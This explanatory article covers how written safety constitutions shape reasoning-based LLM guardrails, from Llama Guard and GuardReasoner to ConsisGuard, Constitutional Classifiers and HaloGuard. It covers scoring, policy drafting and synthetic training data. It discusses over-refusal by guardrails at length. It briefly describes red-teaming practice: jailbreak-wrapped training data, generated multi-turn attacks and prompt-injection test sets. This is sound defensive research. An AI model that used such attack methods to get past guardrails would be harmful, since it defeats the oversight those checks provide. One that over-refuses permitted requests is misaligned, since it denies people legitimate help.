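# How a written safety constitution sets the boundaries for reasoning-based LLM guardrails

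## What are a safety constitution and a reasoning guardrail?

A guardrail is a model that checks the inputs and outputs of another model. Developers add one to products built on a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The guardrail receives a user's message or the assistant's draft answer and returns a verdict, which is a label such as "safe" or "unsafe", sometimes with the category of the violation. The developer decides what happens to a flagged message, and the product's software usually blocks it.

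A safety constitution is a document that defines what the guardrail should flag. It lists the prohibited kinds of content, the category each belongs to, and the criteria that separate a violation from something that merely resembles one. A reasoning-based guardrail writes an analysis of the message, called the rationale, before it gives its verdict. If the constitution governs the rationale and the rationale governs the verdict, a developer can change the guardrail's behaviour by editing the constitution and audit a decision by reading its rationale. Neither condition is guaranteed, and whether each holds is an empirical question.

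### A separate model with two jobs

Developers also train the assistant to refuse harmful requests. This training changes the assistant's parameters, whereas a guardrail leaves them alone. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) describes a guarded assistant as a composition of two functions. The assistant M turns a prompt x into an output y, and the user receives G(y), where the guardrail G either passes y on or suppresses it. A guardrail on the input side does the same to x before M runs. Because G is separate from M, a developer can replace it, retune it or measure its errors without changing the assistant.

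Most large providers want both layers. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) calls the company's own practice "defense in depth." OpenAI's main reasoning models learn the safety policies during training, and separate classifiers also check inputs and outputs. The hope is that the two layers fail on different messages. Even if a jailbreak (a prompt crafted to get around an assistant's safety training) works on the assistant, the guardrail can still block the answer.

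Checking a prompt and checking a response are different tasks, even when one model does both. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and an assistant that suggests going to the zoo and stealing one. The prompt is safe, but the response is unsafe because it falls under criminal planning. A prompt can also be unsafe and its response safe, as when a user asks for something plainly harmful and the assistant declines. The paper, by a team at Meta, argues that users mostly seek information and assistants mostly supply it, so the two sides carry different risks. The team's guardrail switches between the two tasks when the wording of its instructions changes.

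Later guardrails often add a third label for whether the assistant refused or complied. Harm and refusal are separate properties of a response. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) points out that a guardrail that confuses them will score a safe refusal as a violation.

### The scheme in symbols

Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsisGuard*, give the notation that fits the whole subject:

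(R, Y) = f(C, X)

The guardrail f takes the constitution C and an input X, and produces a rationale R and a verdict Y. The input may be a prompt alone or a prompt with its response.

C usually has at least two layers. Inan and colleagues distinguish a taxonomy, which lists the risks of interest, from risk guidelines, which determine where the line runs within each risk. "Criminal planning" is an entry in a taxonomy. Their guideline for it covers statements that encourage, condone or could help people plan specific crimes such as arson, kidnapping or theft, and it applies only where no other category fits. Put that text in as C and the tiger exchange as X. A reasoning-based guardrail might then write, as R, that the answer recommends stealing an animal, that theft is among the listed crimes and that no other category covers it; Y would be "unsafe, criminal planning". (The example is only an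 illustration. Llama Guard itself writes no rationale.)

The order of R and Y matters because an LLM produces text one token, or word fragment, at a time, and each new token depends on those before it. Na writes the probability of a rationale and verdict together as a product. With the constitution added, it reads:

P(R, Y | C, X) = P(R | C, X) · P(Y | C, X, R)

The model first produces the rationale R from the constitution C and the input X, then produces the verdict Y from C, X and R. The rationale can therefore influence the verdict. But because Y also depends on C and X directly, a trained model could still derive Y almost directly from X and make little or no use of R.

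Wang and colleagues therefore state the path C → R → Y as a requirement. They hold that a guardrail is trustworthy only when the rationale applies the constitution correctly and the verdict follows from the rationale. The arrows describe what a developer wants from the model, not necessarily what happens inside it.

Other designs leave out some of the four letters. The traditional moderation classifier is Y = f(X). Its developers write a policy, people label thousands of examples according to it, and the model learns from the labels. As OpenAI wrote in its announcement, such a classifier "never actually sees the safety policy", so any change to the policy requires new training. Llama Guard is Y = f(C, X), with the rules in the input but no rationale. Other guardrails write a rationale without being given a constitution, so a guardrail that reasons is not necessarily reasoning from written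 rules.

### How researchers score a guardrail

Suppose a guardrail checks 1,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful and 900 harmless. It flags 120 of them. Of those, 80 really are harmful and 40 are not. (These numbers are invented.)

Precision is the share of flagged messages that are truly harmful: 80 of 120, or 67%. Recall is the share of harmful messages that the guardrail flags: 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it wrongly flags: 40 of 900, or 4.4%. F1, the number that most papers on guardrails report, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

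F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) ≈ 73%

Accuracy would be misleading here. A guardrail that lets everything through classifies 900 of every 1,000 messages correctly, but it is useless and its F1 is zero. One that flags everything has perfect recall, but its precision is 10% and its F1 is 18%.

One weakness of F1 is that it depends on how common harm is in the test set. If the same guardrail, with the same recall and false-positive rate, checks 100,000 messages of which 100 are harmful, it still catches 80 but now also flags about 4,440 harmless ones. Precision falls below 2% and F1 to about 3.5%, even though the guardrail hasn't changed. Benchmarks tend to contain a much higher share of harmful material than ordinary traffic does, so a guardrail can have a high F1 on a benchmark and still annoy a product's users by repeatedly flagging harmless messages.

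This is why Na also reports recall at a fixed, low false-positive rate. Many guardrails produce a score as well as a label (for Llama Guard, the probability of the first word of its output), and a developer can move the threshold above which a message counts as harmful. A lower threshold catches more harmful messages but also blocks more harmless ones. Kuamr and colleagues hypothesize more generally that no guardrail can reduce the harm it misses without some loss in usefulness or usability, at least under attack or on ambiguous input.

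Papers calculate F1 in different ways. *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) treats "harmful" as the positive class and averages F1 across benchmarks, weighted by their size. Kuamr and colleagues use a *weighted* F1, which computes separate scores for the harmful and harmless classes and weights each by its number of examples. In the invented count, the harmless class has an F1 of about 97% and makes up nine tenths of the messages, so the weighted F1 is about 94%, compared with 73% for the harmful class alone on the same 1,000 verdicts. Comparing F1 figures across papers therefore requires checking which version each one uses.

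### How the design came about

The first tools for checking LLM traffic came from the moderation of online comments. Google's Perspective API and OpenAI's Moderation API are classifiers that use a fixed list of labels and don't take a written policy as input. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that they struggle with new categories and with long, complex conversations.

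Researchers have also used written principles to train the assistant itself. In *Constitutional AI*, a paper from Anthropic, which develops Claude, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) aimed to train a harmless assistant without any human labels identifying harmful outputs. They used roughly ten principles in plain language. A model answered a harmful request, criticised its answer in light of a randomly chosen principle, and rewrote it. The researchers then trained the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compared pairs of answers according to the principles, and its preferences supplied the reward for reinforcement learning.

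Bai and colleagues chose the word "constitution" to convey that a short list of principles can steer an AI system, and that anyone who deploys a general AI system is choosing principles for it, even if those principles stay hidden or implicit. The second point also applies well to guardrails. A classifier trained only on labels still enforces a policy, but nobody can read that policy by inspecting the model.

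A year later, Llama Guard put written rules in the guardrail's own input. Inan and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters on part of a set of 13,997 annotated prompts and responses, using six risk categories. To encourage the model to rely on the categories listed in its input, they deleted categories that the message didn't violate from some training examples. In others they deleted the violated category and changed the correct label to "safe", so a model that ignored the list would get those examples wrong.

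Two guardrails from 2024 came close to reasoning from rules. For *ShieldLM*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2024) had annotators write a strict rule and a loose rule for each controversial case, and trained the model to change its label depending on which rule it received. ShieldLM also explains its verdicts, but it generates the explanation after the verdict, so the explanation cannot affect the verdict. *R²-Guard* (2024) reasons before deciding, but it uses a probabilistic graphical model instead of prose. This is a network that computes how likely one thing is given others, and it encodes the relations between safety categories as explicit logical rules, which people have to specify by hand.

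In January 2025 Liu and colleagues released GuardReasoner, the first widely used reasoning-based guardrail in the sense used here. Existing moderation datasets had labels but no explanations, so they gave GPT-4o each message with its correct label and had it write the reasoning steps leading to that label. This produced about 127,000 examples containing 460,000 steps. After training on these examples, the model attempted each message several times, and a second round of training concentrated on messages it had classified correctly in some attempts and incorrectly in others. The largest version, with eight billion parameters, scored an average of 20.84 F1 points higher than the comparable Llama Guard 3 across 13 benchmarks. Na objects that such comparisons mix the effect of reasoning with differences in architecture, scale and data, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to reasoning.

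"Wide use" here means use in research. Na uses GuardReasoner as the closest baseline and trains on its data, and Wang and colleagues compare their guardrail against it. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) and *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) both begin their accounts of reasoning guardrails with it. We can't tell from these papers how many products run it. GuardReasoner has no constitution. Its input contains a general task instruction, the prompt and the response, and Liu and colleagues consider its independence from fixed categories an advantage.

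*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), also from Anthropic and released the same month, takes nearly the opposite approach. An LLM uses a detailed constitution to generate training examples for guardrails that write no rationale. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, which takes a developer's own policy along with the content to be classified and returns its reasoning and a conclusion.

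| Guardrail | Described by | Written rules in the input when it decides? | Rationale before the verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (2023) | Inan and colleagues | Yes, a taxonomy with guidelines | No |
| ShieldLM (2024) | Zhang and colleagues | Yes, optional custom rules | No, the explanation follows |
| GuardReasoner (2025) | Liu and colleagues | No, a general instruction only | Yes |
| Constitutional classifiers (2025) | Sharma and colleagues | No, the rules generate training data | No |
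| gpt-oss-safeguard (2025) | OpenAI | Yes, the developer's policy | Yes |
| ConsisGuard (2026) | Wang and colleagues | Yes, a safety constitution | Yes |

*AdaGuard* (October 2026) tests its guardrail on changing policies as well as fixed benchmarks, and trains it to skip the rationale on easy examples. Na (2026) goes further and doubts that a guardrail needs to reason at all.

### Three documents with one name

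"Constitution" now refers to texts with quite different uses. Wang and colleagues use the term for the set of safety rules that a guardrail applies to an input. Sharma and colleagues use it for a specification for producing training data, which lists both permitted content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and prohibited content, such as how to purify restricted chemicals. A safety constitution is a text of either kind, and the same document can be used in both ways at different times.

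*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the best-known AI constitution, describes the character and values that Anthropic wants its assistant to have. It is neither a safety constitution nor a reasoning guardrail. Askell and colleagues use the word "constitution" less in the legal sense than in the sense of what a person is made of, and they generally prefer good judgment to strict rules. A guardrail's text has a narrower task, because it must yield the same label for the same kind of message every time. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that clear rules make most sense where errors are severe enough for predictability to become critical, which fairly describes the cases guardrails exist for.

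These uses overlap somewhat. According to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026), Anthropic also uses the character document to generate synthetic data and rank responses, much as Sharma and colleagues use their constitution to generate examples. But the character document is used to produce an assistant with certain dispositions, while Sharma and colleagues' constitution is used to produce a separate model that labels messages.

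## What must the constitution say to draw a usable boundary?

A constitution draws a usable boundary if two careful readers who apply it would agree on how to label most messages that only resemble a violation or that hide one. The wording matters for these messages, whereas almost any wording would cover an obvious violation, such as a request for stolen card numbers.

### One clause and four messages

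Suppose a pharmacy's chat assistant has a guardrail, and the guardrail's constitution contains this clause:

> Generally block messages about the misuse of prescription medicines.

Four messages arrive:

1. "I forgot my blood pressure tablet this morning. Should I take two tonight?"
2. "Which websites sell sleeping pills without a prescription?"
3. "Write a scene where a nurse takes sleeping pills from her ward and a colleague catches her."
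4. "My doctor gave me these painkillers for my back. How many would get me high?"

(The clause, the messages and the verdicts are invented. The verdicts come from applying the text by hand, not from running a model.)

A strict reader blocks the forgetful patient, because an unprescribed double dose is misuse. The same reader blocks the novelist's nurse scene, which is "about" misuse, and the question about getting high, but allows the question about websites because it concerns buying pills, not using them. A pharmacy would probably want the opposite verdict on three of the four. A lenient reader could use the word "generally" to let the patient and the novelist through, but the same reading would also let through the person who wants to get high, because nothing in the clause distinguishes that person from the other two.

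Here is the same clause with the missing parts filled in:

> Prescription medicines. Label each message 1 (violation) or 0 (no violation).
>
> Definition: a prescription medicine is one that a pharmacy may supply only on a prescription.
>
> Violations: the message asks for instructions for, or a depiction of, (a) getting a prescription medicine without a prescription or (b) taking one to get high.
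>
> Permitted: patients' questions about their own medicines, including doses, missed doses, side effects and interactions.
>
> Exception: stories, news summaries and history may depict (a) or (b) if the message does not ask for details that a reader could follow.
>
> Precedence: the exception overrides the violations, and the violations override the permitted list. If the self-harm clause also applies, use it instead.
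>
> Default: if nothing above fits, label the message 0 and log it for human review.

| Message | Vague clause, read strictly | Rewritten clause | What decides the new verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed blood pressure tablet | Block | Allow | The permitted list names missed doses |
| Websites without a prescription | Allow | Block | Violation (a) covers getting, not only using |
| Scene with the nurse | Block | Allow | The exception covers stories without usable detail |
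| Painkillers to get high | Block | Block | Violation (b) overrides the permitted question about a dose |

Three verdicts change, and the fourth stays the same but now has a reason that a reviewer can check. The user is a patient asking about the dose of their own medicine, so the message matches both a violation and the permitted list, and only the line on precedence determines the verdict.

The default applies to messages that nobody foresaw. For example, someone might ask whether they can take their mother's heart tablets through airport security. The medicine isn't theirs, and they aren't trying to obtain it illegally or get high, so the guardrail follows the default, which is to let the message through and log it.

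The new clause still fails on some messages. A parent who wants to block illegal pill sellers on a child's phone might ask for the same list of websites as a buyer, and no line in the constitution allows the parent's request. Someone has to notice that case and add another exception.

### What each part decides

The violations and the permitted list are separate tests, so there are four possible results:

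| | Matches no violation | Matches a violation |
|---|---|---|
| **Matches no permission** | The default decides | Block, unless an exception applies |
| **Matches a permission** | Allow | Precedence decides |

If a constitution contains only prohibitions, the guardrail blocks whatever matches one and, by implication, allows everything else. This covers every case and can work well if the prohibitions are narrow. But most prohibitions use words like "misuse", which are broad enough to cover the patient with the missed tablet. A permission gives the guardrail a written reason to allow that patient's request.

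Permitted conduct and exceptions both lead to "allow", but for different reasons. The permitted list is there to prevent overbroad readings of the violations. For example, no sensible reading would treat a question about a missed dose as a violation, but an overbroad one might. An exception allows content that does fit the wording of a violation, as the nurse scene fits violation (a).

Definitions specify what each term covers. Categories matter most when the product responds differently to different kinds of violation, for example by showing a helpline to users who mention self-harm and a plain refusal to people looking for illegal pills. The rationale can also refer to a specific category.

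Decision criteria separate messages within a single topic. The most familiar criterion is intent. The *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, by OpenAI and ROOST, which maintains open-source moderation tools, contains a sample policy on dangerous challenges for teenagers. The policy allows the question "Where can I buy Benadryl?" (an allergy medicine) but flags it when "to try the challenge" is added. Another criterion is specificity. Under the chemical-weapons constitution of Sharma and colleagues, information about those weapons counts as harmless if it is very basic or vague. A third criterion is context, which includes the audience. The policy for teenagers flags instructions for piercing an ear at home even when they come with safety steps, though a site for adults might reasonably allow them.

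The default determines which kind of error the guardrail makes on messages nobody foresaw. Defaulting to "allow" lowers recall, and defaulting to "block" raises the false-positive rate. A pharmacy can accept lower recall on questions about airport security, but a developer guarding against chemical weapons may well prefer more false positives.

### ConsisGuard's constitution is mostly a list of harms

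Wang and colleagues print the risk taxonomy that serves as ConsisGuard's constitution, so anyone can check which of these parts it contains. They adapted it from *S-Eval*, in which Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) combined government policies on LLMs with companies' content rules, picked out their shared concerns, and grouped them into eight risk dimensions. Yuan, Chen and colleagues then drew on sociology and criminology to subdivide these dimensions into a four-level taxonomy of 102 risks. ConsisGuard's constitution keeps the top two levels (the eight dimensions and their 25 categories) with reworded descriptions.

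| Dimension | Categories | Main condition in the description |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes and illegal activities | Pornographic contraband, drug crimes, dangerous weapons, property infringement, economic crimes | Breaks a law or regulation |
| Hate speech | Abusive curses, cyberbullying, defamation, threats and intimidation | Targets people over protected characteristics and is likely to incite hostility, fear or violence |
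| Physical and mental health | Physical health, mental health | Poses a risk to well-being |
| Ethics and morality | Science ethics, social ethics | Conflicts with accepted moral principles or professional codes |
| Data privacy | Personal privacy, commercial secret | Acquires or exposes confidential information without authorization |
| Cybersecurity | Access control, malicious code, hacker attack, physical security | Undermines the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems |
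| Extremism | Social disruption, extremist ideological trends, violent terrorist activities | Advocates or endorses imposing a radical worldview |
| Inappropriate suggestions | Finance, law, medicine | Gives advice that is unbalanced, incorrect or unduly risky |

The table describes harms in some detail, usually with examples, such as identity documents and health records under data privacy, or viruses, worms and Trojans under cybersecurity. Some descriptions also imply that certain content is allowed. "Unauthorized" leaves room for authorized access, and a rule against advocating or endorsing terrorist groups wouldn't cover a history lesson about one. But the table has no explicit list of allowed content, no exceptions, no order of precedence and no default.

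Some of the conditions also fit their categories badly. The description of hate speech requires an attack based on protected characteristics such as race or religion, yet defamation is listed as a category of hate speech. A malicious lie about a neighbour's finances is defamation but doesn't involve a protected characteristic. A guardrail could flag the lie because it falls under a listed category, or let it pass because it doesn't meet the description.

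The pharmacy messages raise a different problem. The nearest category is "medicine", under inappropriate suggestions, but its description covers bad advice in an assistant's response, not a patient's question about a missed tablet. "Drug crimes" might cover the illegal websites. The S-Eval taxonomy divides that category into prohibited drugs, drug manufacturing, drug trafficking and drug use, but ConsisGuard's table omits these subcategories. Neither taxonomy specifies how to handle a novelist's request.

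Wang and colleagues write that the constitution specifies decision criteria and that the taxonomy is meant to cover "safety-sensitive benign cases", but they acknowledge that it may be incomplete or ambiguous. The closest thing to a permission is in the prompt for the model that scores whether a verdict follows from its rationale. Under that prompt, the model deducts points from a rationale that treats sensitive words in educational content as harmful. This principle is sensible, but it belongs in the constitution, where the guardrail could apply it and a reviewer could cite it.

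It's unclear whether the guardrail receives the table at inference. Wang and colleagues describe the constitution as part of its input, but the inference prompt in their appendix includes an instruction to follow the risk categories strictly and has no place for them.

The gap probably exists because Yuan and colleagues built their taxonomy to generate tests. They trained a model to turn risk definitions into prompts that might provoke harmful answers, and produced 20,000 such prompts plus 200,000 versions with jailbreaks added. A test generator needs descriptions of harm but has little use for a list of harmless requests. A guardrail needs descriptions of both because it receives both harmful and harmless messages.

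Other constitutions also define what is permitted. Sharma and colleagues call permitted categories essential for limiting over-refusal. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, pairs each prohibited behaviour with legitimate uses that resemble it. It argues that a taxonomy can label data but can't specify a decision boundary, because a topic like cybersecurity includes both attacks and defences, and ConsisGuard's table supports this argument.

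ConsisGuard can still learn from its training labels to allow harmless messages, but a developer who wants to allow fiction about drug theft has no line in the constitution to edit.

Attackers can imitate the permissions a constitution adds. Yuan and colleagues trained their model to make risky test prompts harder to detect by adding an innocent background, for instance by presenting a question about making drugs as an academic discussion of chemistry. An exception for "academic purposes" would let that prompt through. The exception in the pharmacy clause therefore depends on the details requested as well as the user's stated reason. Although the guardrail can't verify that someone is really writing a novel, it can check whether the message asks for steps that would work in real life.

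### Advice from OpenAI and ROOST, and what supports it

The guide recommends four sections for any gpt-oss-safeguard policy: instructions, definitions, criteria for violating and non-violating content, and examples. The template has four to six short examples, which should be close to the boundary and on both sides of it. OpenAI also warns against words like "generally" and "usually", one of which caused much of the vagueness in the medicines clause. The policy should state which rule takes precedence when two conflict, and it should provide a way to send ambiguous cases to human review.

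The policy should define the exact format of the verdict and give that instruction twice, near the top and again just before the examples. If reviewers will audit the decisions, the policy can give each rule an identifier and require the guardrail to cite the rules it applied.

OpenAI suggests a policy length of 400 to 600 tokens, or roughly 300 to 450 English words. The model can give reasonable results with policies of about 10,000 tokens, but a long policy may make its answers less reliable, and a short one may lack detail. For a policy with several categories, OpenAI advises compressing each category to 300–600 tokens, including one or two examples on each side of the boundary. At that length, a constitution with ConsisGuard's 25 categories would take 7,500 to 15,000 tokens. A developer could split it up and run the guardrail several times on each message, but that takes more compute.

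Very little of this advice rests on reported measurements. OpenAI attributes the recommended length to "early testing" and reports that putting additional policies in the same prompt causes "small but meaningful degradations in accuracy". It publishes no test set or figures for either claim. The guide presents the rest as lessons from running moderation systems in production. That experience is some evidence for the advice, which also matches how people already write rules for human moderators. But the guide doesn't show how much accuracy a developer loses by writing "usually", or gains by adding a sixth example.

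The guide's own samples don't follow the length advice very closely. The policy on dangerous challenges runs to well over 600 tokens, mostly because it includes so many examples. The sample spam policy defines four levels, SP0, SP2, SP3 and SP4, but instructs the model to lower the severity by one when a case is unclear. An unclear case at SP2 would therefore become SP1, which the policy never defines. A person would probably choose SP0, but it is hard to predict what a guardrail would do.

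Mistakes like this are easy to make and hard to spot by reading the draft. OpenAI suggests running a draft policy through the model before release to find overly broad definitions and unclear examples. Testing the pharmacy clause on a few hundred real customer questions would probably reveal the worried parent's case quickly.

### What happened when researchers added detail to the prompt

Kuamr and colleagues tested how much the wording of a moderation prompt matters. They used four general-purpose LLMs as guardrails (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Mistral Large and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and gave each one three versions of the prompt:

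- The simple version lists ten categories, such as "Non-Violent Crimes (fraud, theft, hacking, property crimes)", and requests a bare 0 or 1.
- The detailed version gives most of those categories a definition and examples, and also requests a confidence score and the violated category.
- The step-by-step version adds four stages of reasoning to the detailed text. The model must analyse the request, identify possible violations, consider context and intent, and then decide.

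They ran every combination on five sets of attacks, including jailbreaks and prompt injections (hidden instructions that try to override the developer's), and on five sets of harmless prompts. Two of the harmless sets consist of messages that look suspicious but aren't. Averaging the published scores over the four models gives this picture:

| Prompt | Mean F1, attacks | Mean F1, harmless prompts | Mean time per attack prompt |
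|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.81 | 0.96 | 1.2 s |
| Detailed | 0.86 | 0.95 | 2.1 s |
| Step-by-step | 0.87 | 0.92 | 6.0 s |

The detailed prompt beat the simple one on attacks in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. On harmless prompts, it scored lower in 18 of 20, with one tie and one small gain. Most of the losses were tiny, but on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts designed to trigger false alarms, Mistral's F1 fell from 0.951 to 0.882 with the detailed prompt and to 0.825 with the step-by-step one.

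Those F1 figures understate the change. If every message in a test set is harmless, the weighted F1 depends only on the false-positive rate f:

F1 = 2(1 − f) / (2 − f)

On that assumption, Mistral wrongly flagged about 9% of the PHTest prompts with the simple version, 21% with the detailed one and 30% with the step-by-step one.

Step-by-step reasoning did not consistently improve on the detailed prompt. On attacks it scored higher in ten combinations, lower in nine and the same in one. Gemini improved on all five attack sets, and Claude's score on very long jailbreak prompts rose from 0.574 to 0.769. But Mistral's score on a set of advanced jailbreaks fell from 0.963 to 0.789. On harmless prompts the step-by-step version did worse in 16 of 20 combinations, and it took about three times as long.

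Kumar and colleagues' detailed prompt seems to make guardrails stricter because it adds prohibitions, not because it is detailed. Their paper describes the prompt as containing decision heuristics, but the version in the appendix consists almost entirely of prohibitions, with no list of permitted content and no exceptions. One clause prohibits models from assisting anyone in using regulated or controlled substances, with tobacco and alcohol among the examples. Read literally, it covers a patient who asks how to take a prescribed opioid safely. Adding more prohibitions gives the model more ways to match a message to a violation, but no new grounds for clearing it.

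The step-by-step prompt produced more false alarms even though it tells the model to consider educational purposes and benign interpretations. It doesn't define what makes a purpose legitimate or how much weight to give a benign interpretation. The false alarms may occur because the model must name potential violations at the second stage but has no rule for dismissing them at the third. This explanation is a guess, since the experiment didn't vary these instructions separately.

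The gain on attacks has a possible confound too. The simple prompt mentions only illegal or harmful activities, whereas the detailed prompt's definition of a violation includes any attempt to get around an assistant's safety measures. The attack sets are full of such attempts, so some of the improvement may come from that one phrase and not from the ten longer definitions.

All the researchers work for Enkrypt AI, whose guardrails appear elsewhere in the same tables. Their affiliation matters little for this comparison because the three prompts ran on other companies' models. The age of those models matters more, since newer ones may handle long instructions better. The study did not test a fourth prompt, identical to the detailed one but with a list of permitted content for each category. If that prompt improved the scores on harmless inputs without lowering the scores on attacks, it would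 show that the one-sided text caused the false alarms, not its length.

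## How does a written constitution train a guardrail?

Kumar and colleagues put rules in a prompt, which leaves the model unchanged. Developers can also use a constitution to change a guardrail's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Some have an LLM write training examples from the constitution, and the trained guardrail then works without the constitution in its prompt. Others keep rules in the prompt throughout training and change them from one example to the next, which trains the guardrail to read the rules it is given.

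### Turning rules into examples

Sharma and colleagues start from a constitution that lists prohibited and permitted content. A "helpful-only" model, an LLM trained to be useful but not to refuse, writes queries for the entries on both lists, then writes harmful and harmless answers to each query. An ordinary assistant would decline much of this work. Even the helpful-only model sometimes refuses, so another LLM finds and removes the refusals.

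Each query gets its label from the rule it was written for, so nobody has to annotate it. A query written for the entry "purifying restricted chemicals", for example, is labeled harmful. The pharmacy constitution could work the same way. Requests for websites that sell sleeping pills without a prescription would be written for violation (a) and labeled harmful, while questions about missed doses would be written for the permitted list and labeled harmless.

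Sharma and colleagues then multiply the examples by translating them into other languages, paraphrasing them, changing the system prompt around them, wrapping them in known jailbreaks, and combining these changes. Each new version keeps the original label, so the guardrail trains on a harmful request in French and inside a role-play as well as in plain English. They also give the helpful-only model descriptions of jailbreaking techniques and prompt it to generate new attacks, including long ones that spread over several turns. Finally, they add ordinary harmless queries, which they collected from contractors rather than from users' chats.

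This material is used to train two classifiers. The input classifier is an LLM that receives the user's message inside a template describing the task, and the next token it predicts is the verdict. It is also trained to block messages that try to set up a code with the assistant. The output classifier would miss these exchanges because it receives only the answer, which might look like gibberish or a harmless recipe.

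The output classifier has to work while the assistant is still writing. Let t₁ … t_T be the tokens of a complete answer, and let y be its label, with 1 for harmful. After each token the classifier estimates

p(y = 1 | t₁ … t_T′), where T′ ≤ T,

which is the probability that the *complete* answer will be harmful, given the first T′ tokens. During training every partial answer carries the label of the whole, so the classifier learns to predict where an answer is heading. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the product stops the answer there. The user has already seen the earlier words and nobody can take them back, so one high score settles the matter. Sharma and colleagues therefore shift the training target gradually from the score at each token to the highest score so far.

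At a fixed false-positive rate, classifiers trained on more examples generally caught more jailbreaks, and so did classifiers trained with more kinds of variation. Sharma and colleagues reduced false alarms in the second version of their classifiers. They substantially expanded the harmless list, recalibrated the thresholds, and added variations, so it is unclear how much the expanded list contributed on its own.

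### A harmless twin for every harmful subcategory

The chemical-weapons constitution covers one narrow field, but *HaloGuard 1.0* (July 2026) applies the same method to most of what a general moderation policy would cover. Its constitution has 46 policies, of which 29 describe harms, from chemical weapons to defamation and copyright infringement, and 17 describe harmless topics such as programming, cooking and health. The policies divide into 490 categories and 2,940 subcategories.

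The violence policy illustrates what a subcategory contains. Under arson, it has an entry for choosing and using accelerants. The entry lists words that harmful and legitimate requests would share, such as "pour pattern" and "ignition point". It also lists the legitimate uses most easily confused with the harm, including reports on fire investigations and advice on campfires. Three settings vary how the user asks (directly, in a role-play or hypothetically), how much detail they want, and what format the answer should take. Each has three values, so this entry defines 27 kinds of request.

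For each harmful subcategory the generator also writes a twin, a harmless request on the same topic that keeps as much of the vocabulary as possible. Researchers call such a pair a paired counterfactual. A pair for the pharmacy might look like this (both messages are invented):

- Harmful: "Which websites sell sleeping pills without a prescription?"
- Harmless: "Which agencies shut down websites that sell sleeping pills without a prescription?"

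Suppose a training set contains 100 messages with the phrase "without a prescription", of which 95 are violations. A guardrail that flags every message with the phrase gets 95% of them right, which leaves few errors for training to correct. If each violation is then paired with a harmless twin that also contains the phrase, the same shortcut gets only 95 of 195 messages right, or 49%. The phrase no longer helps identify violations, so the guardrail can reduce its errors only by using what differs between the twins, which is what the user is trying to do.

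This only works if the harmful and harmless requests don't differ in other ways. If the harmful requests were shorter, or if only they were wrapped in role-play, the guardrail could learn that difference instead. HaloGuard's pipeline therefore applies the same jailbreak wrappers and encodings to both kinds of request, and models the style of both on real prompts from existing datasets. It also puts a prompt, its twin and all their translations in the same split of the data. Otherwise the guardrail could be tested on the twin of a prompt it was trained on, and recognising the topic might be enough to pass.

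The twins may introduce a shortcut of their own. Each uses one of nine legitimate angles, such as law, history, journalism or law enforcement, and names several real statutes, cases, agencies or datasets. A guardrail could learn to treat messages that mention a statute as harmless. Some of the wrappers add a false claim of authority or an educational pretext to a harmful request, which should discourage this shortcut, but the report includes no test of whether it does.

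The finished corpus contains 1,259,451 records:

| Kind of record | Number | Share | Error it should prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 440,545 | 35.0% | Missed harm |
| Harmless requests close to a particular harm | 602,769 | 47.9% | Blocking a legitimate question on a sensitive topic |
| Ordinary harmless requests | 216,137 | 17.2% | Blocking everyday messages |

Harmless records make up almost two thirds of the total.

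### How well HaloGuard works, and how much the twins contribute

The developers trained two HaloGuard models, with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters. Across seven English benchmarks, the small model has an average F1 of 90.9 and the large one has 92.0 or 92.1, depending on the page. The best of the other open guardrails compared, PolyGuard-Qwen, has seven billion parameters and averages 87.0. The small HaloGuard model wrongly flags 4.3% of harmless prompts and misses 9.5% of harmful ones, though the developers attribute most of the apparent misses to wrong labels in the benchmarks. *HaloGuard 1.0* gives the large model's false-positive rate as 3.5% in one place and 4.7% in another, so it isn't clear whether the large model raises fewer false alarms than the small one or more.

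Some of the advantage may come from familiarity with the benchmarks' style. The real prompts used as style examples include the training portions of four of the seven benchmarks. The developers kept the test portions out, but a guardrail that has learned from text in a benchmark's style may still do better on that benchmark. Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because the small model also beats every other guardrail on OpenAI's moderation benchmark, which isn't among the listed style sources, with an F1 of 83.7 against 81.0 for the runner-up. It also trails the best competitor by almost five points on the original Aegis benchmark, which is a listed source.

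The report doesn't test the twins directly, which would mean training the same model on the same amount of data without them. Its closest evidence came by accident, when the developers translated only the harmful requests into other languages for an early version of the corpus. The resulting guardrail learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm, and it flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. Translating the harmless twins too reduced the problem. This is good evidence that a one-sided corpus teaches shortcuts and that balance helps, although script is a much cruder signal than the word "accelerant".

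The repair was also incomplete. In the developers' multilingual test, the small model still flags 68.5% of harmless prompts in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones, compared with 22.1% in English. *HaloGuard 1.0* attributes this to thin coverage, noting that harmful records make up only 28.7% and 30.1% of the data in those two groups. But the European and Semitic group has an even lower share, 26.7%, and the small model wrongly flags only 16.2% of harmless prompts there. The share of harmful records therefore can't explain the difference by itself. Worse translations, or a base model that is weaker in Tamil than in Spanish, seem at least as likely to be the cause.

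### Changing the rules during training

A guardrail trained on HaloGuard's corpus learns one constitution. To learn to apply rules in general, a guardrail must be trained on different rules, with examples whose correct answers depend on the rules given.

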